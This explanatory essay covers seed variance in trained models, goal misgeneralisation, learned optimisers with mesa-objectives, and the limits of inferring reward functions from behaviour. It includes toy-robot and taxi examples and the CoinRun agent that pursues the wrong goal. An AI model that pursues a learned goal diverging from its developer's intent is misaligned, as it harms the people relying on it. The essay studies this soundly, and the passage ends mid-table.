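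The researchers then tested the models on sentences where a crude shortcut fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that labels the second sentence as implied whenever it reuses the words of the first will get this wrong. The models' accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. They were fairly consistent on most of the other sentence types in the test.

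Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best model had not mastered the construction. The models do seem to fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that relied on the shortcut and those that did better lay in separate basins. Basins are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

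D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed also matters in pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text. They pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

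### Newer and larger models

Changing the training seed does not always change performance much. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three language models with 3 billion weights, trained from different seeds, averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a range of tasks. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size. The only two outliers were runs of the largest model in which the loss briefly spiked during training.

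*Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, describes models with 1.3 billion weights whose benchmark scores varied greatly from seed to seed, even when every run had the same data in the same order. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because an average over many tasks can hide swings on single tasks. Scores for the 3-billion-weight models, for instance, spanned 1.6 points on a grammar test.

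Models with equal scores can also give different answers. In the PolyPythias runs, agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example in which two fine-tuned models both score 60% but share only 20% of their predictions. For yes-or-no questions, 20% is the smallest overlap the error-sum limit allows.

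Some of the variation in scores arises only because test sets are finite. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate on one test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but they estimated that it would be only 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar cases. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences in accuracy between runs.

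There is some evidence that larger models become more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of PolyPythias models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the models became much less alike for a while, even as all of them improved. Later they slowly converged, and the larger ones did so faster. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models agreed least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The trend was measured on ordinary text, and it may not extend to current systems because the largest model had only 410 million weights.

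Models that are equally accurate on familiar inputs can differ widely on new ones. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a 2-billion-weight speech recognition model six times from identical starting weights, using different random seeds. On held-out recordings like those in training, the six runs' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they spread over 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst. Three runs of an 8-billion-weight version spread over 0.06 points on the familiar recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice. The smaller spread on Common Voice does not show that size helps, because three runs will usually spread less than six. More varied training audio reduced the seed's influence on how error rates differed between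 demographic groups, but did not eliminate it.

Sometimes the runs split into groups by score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many model sizes the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, so an average score would describe neither cluster.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the source of such differences. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The final pretraining losses were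 within 5% of one another, and the typical model answered 89% of new questions of the same kind correctly. On questions that mixed cities from both regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing models by lowest pretraining loss hardly helped, since only two of the best 27 were among the 15 that scored at least 30% on the mixed questions.

Yang and Park then tried to transfer one of the best models' ability to two poor ones. Training the poor models to imitate its outputs on pretraining text raised how often they predicted the same next character as it did from 81% to about 84%, but their accuracy on mixed questions stayed at about 7%. Training them to match its internal activity, and continuing this during fine-tuning, raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. The models' outputs on familiar text had been a poor guide to what they could learn next. But the poor models failed at the new questions,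 and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were competently pursuing a different goal.

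## When a difference inside a model is a difference of goal

Two models with the same score can differ internally in at least four ways. Their weights may differ only in labelling, as when two neurons swap places. The models may rely on different features of their input. They may use the same features but compute their answers by different algorithms. Or they may have different internal objectives, so that one robot works to get red things into the bin and another works to get round things into it.

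Models with different internal objectives have different goals by definition, while relabelling a model's weights never changes its goal. Reliance on different features may or may not be a difference of goal. Suppose one robot recognises the bin by its colour and another by its position. If someone repaints the bin, the first robot can no longer find it, but the two robots still have the same goal. If the robots instead use different features to recognise the things they collect, they may fill the bin with different things, which would be a difference of goal.

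### Two algorithms for one sum

The standard example of different algorithms for one task comes from networks that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, with totals wrapping around at 59. The networks they analysed place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) for some fixed angle w.

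The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points, using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and its counterpart for sines. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer.

The "pizza" algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3, the midpoint of 12 and 4 and the midpoint of 10 and 6 all lie on the line from 2 to 8, and each of these pairs adds up to 4. In general, pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. Its scores are approximately

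|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which approaches zero as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different totals, but both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock face. The network compensates for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three.

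Both networks answer perfectly when undamaged. The researchers told them apart by the score each network gave to the right answer. They measured how much this score varies among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart, as a fraction of how much it varies among all pairs. This fraction was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on its design. As the researchers increased the strength of attention, a component that lets a network multiply its inputs together, the networks switched abruptly from pizza to clock.

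Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the same two networks and argued that they use a single algorithm. They studied all the first-layer neurons associated with one circle together, rather than one at a time. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the points formed the filled disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks of both designs gave very similar results. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) also treats both as versions of one abstract procedure, but acknowledges low-level differences.

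*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the older distinction. It applies the measure from Zhong and colleagues to its own networks and gets values between 0.976 and 0.990, which puts them all on the clock side. It also warns against classifying networks by how well a formula fits, because the mathematical components of each algorithm explain 81% of the variation in an artificial example of the other. The disagreement is partly about the level of description, since one group measured the final scores and the other relies mainly on evidence from the first layer.

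This disagreement matters little for questions about goals. Both networks correctly answer all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so no new sum could reveal a difference in their goals.

### As-if goals and internal objectives

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program by supposing that it wants to win than by tracing its calculations. An as-if goal is a goal that someone attributes to a system to predict it this way.

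Shah and colleagues, inspired by Dennett, distinguish a model's capabilities from the goals consistent with its behaviour. Its capabilities include both the tasks it already performs well and those it could perform well after a little tuning. Goal misgeneralisation requires that, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task and its behaviour is consistent with another goal but not with the intended one.

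Hubinger and colleagues define goals by what happens inside the system. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. When training produces such a system, they call its objective a mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for anything, although the person who designed it did.

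In the broader sense, an internal objective is a represented outcome that guides the choice of actions, and it does not have to involve search. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

A representation must guide action to count as a goal, which rules out some plausible candidates. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept running to the right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the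 wrong prediction, because the critic helps train the actor but does not choose the moves.

How the system uses the representation also matters. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that a planner that maximises a reward function behaves exactly like one that minimises its negative. Suppose a researcher finds that a robot stores a score of −1 for each red thing in the bin. The researcher cannot tell whether the robot seeks or avoids having red things in the bin without knowing whether the rest of the system acts to raise or lower the score.

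### A lookup table, a bundle of habits and a planner

Imagine three robots in a room of 10 by 10 squares, with one red thing on the floor and a bin in the corner. Each robot carries the red thing to the bin by a shortest route.

One robot uses a lookup table that lists an action for every situation. The robot and the red thing can each be on any of 100 squares, which makes 10,000 situations, plus 100 more in which the robot is carrying the thing. An engineer filled in the table by running a planning program on each situation, then deleted the program.

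The second robot has a few habits. When its gripper is empty, it steps towards any red patch it can see, and when it is full, it steps towards the bin. The third robot plans. It uses a map of the room to work out where different routes would lead, scores each route by whether the red thing ends up in the bin, and follows the best one.

If all three choose in the same way between equally short routes, no observer could tell them apart in this room.

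| Robot | Behaviour consistent with fetching red things? | Internal objective? | What it does if a wall blocks the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | No | Pushes against the wall |
| Habits | Yes | No | Pushes against the wall |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Goes round |

The lookup table is like the bottle cap, because the planning took place in the program that the engineer deleted. The robot with habits is a harder case, because its red detector guides its movements. But the detector registers only what is in front of the robot now, and nothing inside the robot represents the outcome of having a red thing in the bin. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction in biology. They suggest that plants follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while humans also pursue objectives of their own.

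Once the wall is up, the robot with the table and the robot with the habits no longer fetch red things, so the as-if goal doesn't apply to either of them. Both have lost an ability without acquiring another goal.

Suppose two robots are each put in an open room with a red cube and a green ball. One is a planner that scores routes by whether a round object ends up in the bin, and the other has a habit of stepping towards round objects. Both will fetch the ball. If the developer wanted red objects, and either robot could fetch them after a little tuning, both are cases of goal misgeneralisation by Shah and colleagues' definition. But only the planner has an internal objective. Langosco and colleagues also say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without learned optimisation, and that their own experiments do not demonstrate learned optimisation.

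We can predict more about how a system will behave in new situations if it has an internal objective than if it only acts as if it had a goal. The planner will find its way around new walls as long as they appear on its map, but how the robot with habits handles something new depends on its particular habits.

A table could in principle match the planner everywhere, but it would need a separate list for each layout of obstacles. If each of the 100 squares may or may not contain an obstacle, there are 2^100 layouts, or about 10^30. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same contrast in modular addition. A model that memorises answers can do as well on the training pairs as one that has learned the rule, but only the model that has learned the rule can also answer correctly for pairs outside the training set.

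Competence in a wide range of new situations is evidence against a lookup table. It is weaker evidence against habits, because a good habit can also work in many new situations. For example, a robot that keeps one hand on the wall will get round many obstacles without planning.

### The reward that copies a policy

If anything can count as a goal, then every system has an as-if goal and the notion is empty. Armstrong and Mindermann write down a reward function that shows why. For any policy π that always takes the same action in the same state, let

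R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

For any policy π, we can define a reward function that gives one point for each step on which an agent does what π does. Over ten steps, π gets ten points, the maximum. So there is a reward function for which spinning on the spot is optimal, and another for which pushing against a wall is optimal. A reward function that always gives zero is even less informative, because every policy is optimal for it.

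The construction needs a small change if a task can end early. Suppose π sends a robot down the stairs on its third step, which ends a task that could have lasted ten. The robot earns three points. A robot that refused that step would lose one point, but it might then follow π for the remaining seven steps and finish with nine. To make π optimal, the reward must stop permanently as soon as an agent does anything that π would not, so it depends on the agent's whole history. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) argues that some reward function exists for any behaviour a developer might want. Its argument uses a reward of this general form, which the agent receives only while its history belongs to a chosen set.

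The same trick works for things that nobody would call agents. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap "optimises" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches. The essay still argues that there are pressures towards goal-directed behaviour, and the trick does not refute this. It shows only that every system can be accurately described as maximising something, whether or not it has goals.

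The main fault of the copying reward is that no one can use it to predict what the robot will do, because writing down the reward for a state requires already knowing what the robot does there. "It fetches red things" is a useful description because it lets an observer predict what the robot will do when the red thing is somewhere new. Shah and colleagues therefore ask for a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible, but they leave the observer to judge what is trivial.

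Another limit is to count only goals about outcomes, such as where things end up. If a robot shuttles between two squares when it could stay on either, no goal of this kind favours shuttling over staying put. Whatever the reward for being on each square, the robot would earn at least as much by staying on the better one.

Langosco and colleagues tried a stricter limit in a small grid world, where they allowed only goals of the form "reach this square". They compared the probability of a path if the policy were pursuing one of these goals with its probability if the policy were an arbitrary rule. One policy kept heading for its target's training position after the target had moved, and they calculated a 0.9999 probability that it was goal-directed. For another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was only 0.067 when it started from a new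 position. But the test uses only the paths, so the robot with a complete lookup table would also pass in its own room.

Preferring simple rewards does not reliably rule out the copying reward, even though that reward looks cumbersome because it specifies an action for every state. If a short program produces the policy, a short rule also describes the reward: give one point for doing whatever the program would do. Armstrong and Mindermann build on this to show that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

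### A hundred taxis

Gross and colleagues checked with unusual care that policies with internal differences behaved alike. Their policies drive a simulated taxi, which has to pick up passengers and take them to their destinations before its fuel runs out. The input has ten features, including the taxi's position, its fuel, the passenger's location and destination, and the number of jobs done. The researchers computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks to copy these actions, varying only the random seed.

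To determine whether two taxis behave identically, the researchers mapped every ride that each policy could produce. Watching the taxis drive would not have been enough, because after the first job each new passenger appears at random in one of four places, so a policy might succeed on a thousand rides and fail on the next. Starting from the initial state, a program looks up the policy's action and adds every state that could follow, along with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until there are no more to add.

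The result is a Markov chain, which consists of the states the taxi can reach and the probabilities of moving between them. A program called a model checker uses this chain to calculate the exact probability that the taxi completes five jobs. Two policies with the same chain behave identically on every possible ride, although they may differ in states that neither reaches.

The 100 policies fell into ten groups, and policies within a group behaved identically. The largest group had 82 policies, all certain to complete the five jobs. The other 18 were less reliable, and some never completed all five, although every policy had learned from the same examples.

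To compare the 82 policies internally, the researchers used saliency, which measures how much a network's output would change if one feature of the input changed slightly. They ranked the ten features by saliency for each policy, and the rankings differed. The 21 rankings they print come in nine different orders, but the differences look modest because the top five features are always the same: whether the task is over, the fuel, the taxi's two coordinates, and a feature for the passenger.

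The researchers then gave five policies with different rankings more than five jobs. The table shows the probability that each policy completes all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

The longer tasks were possible, since an optimal policy completes even ten jobs with certainty. On their own, the five policies had an average 42% chance of completing seven jobs. A majority vote among them was certain to complete seven but never completed eight. It is possible to complete all ten with certainty by choosing only among actions that at least one of the five policies would take, but the researchers needed a model checker to establish this.

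The study is good evidence that policies can behave identically in training while differing internally, and then behave differently in a new situation. The verification removes the usual worry that the policies had already behaved differently in some rare case nobody saw.

It does not show that the policies had different goals. The taxis differed in how many jobs they could complete, which is a difference in competence. Gross and colleagues do not report that any failing taxi reliably did something else, such as taking passengers to the wrong address. The training examples came from a five-job task, so they presumably included no sixth job, and the networks may simply have extrapolated differently.

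The saliency rankings add little evidence about goals. The top feature in every printed ranking marks whether the task is over. This feature presumably stays constant while the taxi still has decisions to make, and if so, it cannot explain why the taxi's actions change from one moment to the next. A ranking also does not show what a policy uses a feature for. Fuel could rank high both for a taxi that checks its fuel to avoid being stranded and for one whose goal is a full tank.

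Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure might change which policies count as internally different. They also report no tests of policies with matching rankings on the longer tasks, so it is unclear whether the differences in ranking were related to the failures. Evidence of different goals would require taxis that all drive competently after the change but reliably take their passengers to different places.

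## What optimal behaviour reveals about a reward function

Reinforcement learning turns a reward function into a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent and tries to infer the reward function that explains its behaviour. Most of this research is about learning what people want, but the same mathematics applies when a developer wants to infer the goal of a trained robot.

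In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied agents that behave optimally. The key difficulty they identified is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Constant rewards, such as the all-zero reward in the previous section, are always among them because they make every policy optimal.

Their remedy was to choose a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This excludes constant rewards, under which all policies tie, but it is only a rule of thumb, because an agent may care very little about the difference between its policy and the alternatives.

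### When ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much ambiguity about the reward function each kind of data leaves. In the paper, f(R) is the data that an agent with reward function R would produce if the observer could collect an unlimited amount. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and no observer with only that kind of data can tell them apart.

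Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer. Let g(R) be the thing the observer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy for a particular room. The data are good enough for that purpose if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For example, the rewards for red things and for round things fall in the same class when the only evidence is recordings from the toy robots' training room. A developer can use either reward to build a second robot for the same room, but needs to tell them apart to predict what the robot will do among red cubes and green balls.

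### Potential shaping

Some reward functions look very different but lead to the same behaviour almost everywhere. To see how, it helps to know that agents in this literature usually discount future rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. An agent's return is the discounted total of its rewards.

Suppose an agent starts in state A and can move to B, then from B to C, where the task ends. It can also stay where it is or go back from B to A. Its only reward is 1 for entering C. The best policy is to go straight to C, and with a discount factor of 0.9, the return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

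Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is 5 at B and 0 elsewhere, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 |

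The return for going from A to C is now 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before. The agent gains nothing by collecting the 4.5 repeatedly, because going back to A gives a reward of −5, and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. At B, going on to C is now worth −4 instead of 1, and staying at B forever is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5 instead of 0. Both options are worth 5 less than before, so the agent still prefers C.

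The potentials of intermediate states cancel along any path, because the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. After n steps, the return has changed by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect.

This reasoning does not depend on where each action leads, so it holds in every environment with the same states and discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve them is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

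With the shaped rewards, the agent behaves exactly like one that wants only to reach C, even though the rewards, read as a list of likes and dislikes, suggest that it loves B and hates C. Two reward functions that differ by shaping therefore describe the same as-if goal. This also matters when looking for goals inside a system, because a large internal reward for reaching some state does not mean that the system is trying to end up there.

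### Redistribution and transfer

Other differences between reward functions have no effect in training but matter later. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 or a gamble that leads to X or Y with equal probability. One agent gets a reward of 1 either way. Another, the X-seeker, gets 4 for reaching X and −2 for reaching Y. The gamble's average reward is 1 for both agents, so both always take it.

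Now suppose the gamble changes so that it always leads to Y. The indifferent agent still gets 1, so it keeps gambling. The X-seeker would get −2, so it switches to the safe action. Both agents are fully competent before and after the change, and they now choose differently because their reward functions differ.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of difference S′-redistribution. If τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, redistribution is any change to the rewards that preserves the average

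Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. A next state that never occurs has a probability of zero, so the reward for reaching it can be anything.

They also prove a theorem about learning a reward function in one environment and using it in another. Take any true reward function, and pick any number L(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The true rewards can be redistributed so that each action's average reward in each state stays the same in the training environment, but equals L(s, a) in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities have changed. So if the data cannot distinguish the true rewards from redistributed ones, they put no limit on the average rewards that the inferred function could give those actions in the new environment.

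The proof amounts to solving two equations for each action. If x and y are the rewards for X and Y, the gamble requires

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 (training)

0x + 1y = L (new environment).

The solution is y = L and x = 2 − L for any L. Such equations always have a solution when the two sets of probabilities differ, because two different sets that each add up to 1 can't be multiples of each other.

The rewards may have to be very large, though. If the gamble shifts only slightly, to a 49% chance of X and a 51% chance of Y, the rewards must be 151 for X and −149 for Y to make it worth −2. An observer who knew that every reward lay between −10 and 10 could work out that the gamble was still worth at least 0.82, more than the safe action. The theorem is most worrying when the environment changes a lot or when the rewards have no known bound.

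It also requires rewards that depend on the successor state, the state an action leads to. Many researchers assume that rewards can depend only on the current state and action. Under that assumption, reward can't be redistributed among successor states, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the strong result fails. But goals about outcomes, such as getting a red thing into a bin, concern where actions lead.

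A weaker form of the problem remains even when rewards can depend only on the current state. Suppose all the rewards come one step later, so that the agent gets them for being in X or Y, whatever it does there. The observer still cannot tell the agent that doesn't care from the X-seeker, because the choice to gamble depends only on the average reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, more generally, for a standard model of slightly random agents, behaviour in one environment leaves a set of possible rewards specific to that environment, but demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity.

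### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues derive the remaining ambiguity for many kinds of data. The table covers the main ones, assuming that the data are unlimited.

| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Recordings of an optimal agent | The same, plus most changes in states it never visits |
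| The choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for steps that no episode can include |
| Noisy comparisons of episodes and parts of episodes | Only rewards for impossible steps |

For optimal actions, the exact condition is that some function Ψ, which gives each state a value, satisfies

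average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when action a is optimal under R₁. Someone who wants to construct an alternative reward function can choose any values Ψ, give the optimal actions just enough reward to reach them, and give all other actions less. The observer learns which actions are best but not by how much. In the gambling example, the safe action could be worth 0.99 or −1,000.

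This result assumes that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, an action the agent never takes could be as good as the one it does take, and a constant reward would again fit the behaviour.

Recordings contain less information than the full policy because an optimal agent never enters many states. The rewards in those states can take any values that don't make it worthwhile for the agent to leave its usual path. The toy robot can't reach a red cube from its training room, so recordings made there provide no information about how much it values one.

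An agent that makes mistakes is more informative. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to

exp(β × A(s, a)).

Here A(s, a) is the value of the action minus the value of the best action, and β measures how consistently the agent chooses better actions. If β = 1 and two actions differ in value by 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. If they differ by 2, it does so 88% of the time. An observer can therefore work out the difference in value from how often the agent takes each action. The observer still can't detect shaping or redistribution, because neither affects these differences.

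The sizes of the differences also reveal how the agent's reward function ranks whole policies, including bad ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the result that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Optimal behaviour identifies only the policies at the top of this ranking, which may not be enough if someone later trains another system on the inferred rewards and the training stops short of the optimum.

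Comparisons come from asking people which of two clips of behaviour they prefer. In the usual model, if the clips have returns G₁ and G₂, the probability of preferring the second is

P = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

An observer could find the reward for one step by asking people to compare the step with an empty clip, whose return is zero. If they prefer the step with probability P, the formula gives its reward as R = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)). With β = 1, people would prefer the step from A to B over the empty clip 50% of the time under the original rewards and about 99% of the time under the shaped ones. The observer could also use such comparisons to tell whether reaching X is worth 1 or 4.

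Complete episodes are less useful here. If every episode starts at A, each has the same return under the original and shaped rewards, so comparing episodes can't distinguish the two rewards. Comparisons of any kind also require someone who can answer questions. If a robot only acts, its developer has only its choices and recordings of them.

Perfectly consistent people would be less informative than people who make this kind of mistake, because their answers reveal only the order of their preferences. Suppose that, in a task that ends after one step, people always prefer a prize to a safe payment and a safe payment to nothing. If the safe payment is worth 1, the prize could be worth 3 or 1.5. A 50% chance of the prize would then be worth either 1.5 or 0.75, so the agent can't work out from the order whether to gamble. The other data in the table are enough to find an optimal policy for the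 environment they came from.

Systematic errors can be informative too. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, but an over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows the agent is over-optimistic can therefore learn from its movement which reward it prefers.

### Slightly wrong assumptions

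All these results assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent makes decisions. Skalse and Abate studied what happens if the model is slightly wrong. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible for the standard models, however small the mistake. The three-state example suggests why. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.898, its only reward is 1 for entering C, and the observer believes the discount factor is 0.9. The observer cannot distinguish the agent's rewards from any version shaped with a factor of 0.9, including one with a potential of 100 at B. With those shaped rewards and the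 true discount factor, staying at B for ever is worth about −98, and going on to C is worth −99. The observer could therefore infer a reward function under which the agent should stay at B, although the agent always goes on to C.

Mistakes about where actions lead have the same effect, through redistribution. Small errors in measuring the policy can also lead the observer to mistake a goal for its opposite. If β = 1, an agent that prefers red things to round things by 0.01 chooses red 50.25% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Considering only reward functions with large numbers does not solve this, because the large numbers may be potentials that cancel out. In the Boltzmann model, however, a wrong value of β does not change the inferred ranking of policies.

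These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. An observer with good reason to exclude potentials as large as 100 could do better. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates may help, but the true reward function must still be among them.

### Goals and rationality

An observer who does not know how rational the agent is faces a more basic problem. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We assume the student underestimated the work, but someone who inferred the student's wishes from the behaviour might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

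Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function then fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores its input and always produces π. A robot that fetches red things could be any of these, which include the reversed sign and the copying reward from the previous section:

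| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 1 for each red thing in the bin |
| Minimises reward | −1 for each red thing in the bin |
| Ignores reward and fetches red things | Zero, or anything else |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing whatever this robot does |

Watching the robot in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because all four descriptions can fit its behaviour there too.

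Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which reward function is correct, because a simple policy also has a simple copying reward. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this point to pairs of planners and reward functions, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program. Running a pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows need only a little more code than the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes little code, so "minimises −R" is about as simple as "maximises R".

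They also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pair. To describe a human, it would have to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They describe these arguments as mostly qualitative.

One objection to this last step is that a reasonable account of human behaviour, even if complex, could still be the simplest way to generate that behaviour. If a robot plans to get red things into a bin, the shortest program for its policy may contain that planner and that reward function. The unhelpful pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to be built from that program. Reasoning similar to the last step would also count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since one can always propose a "law" that the observed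 events simply happen. However, the objection does not remove the ambiguity of sign.

A developer who only wants to predict the robot can use either description. But separating the reward function from its planner is dangerous. If someone gives −R to a new system that is good at maximising reward, that system will keep red things out of the bin.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which goals are likely. People presumably share many of these, since they often agree about what others want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested two such assumptions in simulations: that the agent is close to optimal, and that the observer already knows the agent's rewards in some tasks.

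Their simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by immediate rewards. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning and used it to infer the rewards. They then calculated how much true reward an optimal planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards.

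| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Treat every agent as optimal | 67.0% |
| Treat every agent as Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
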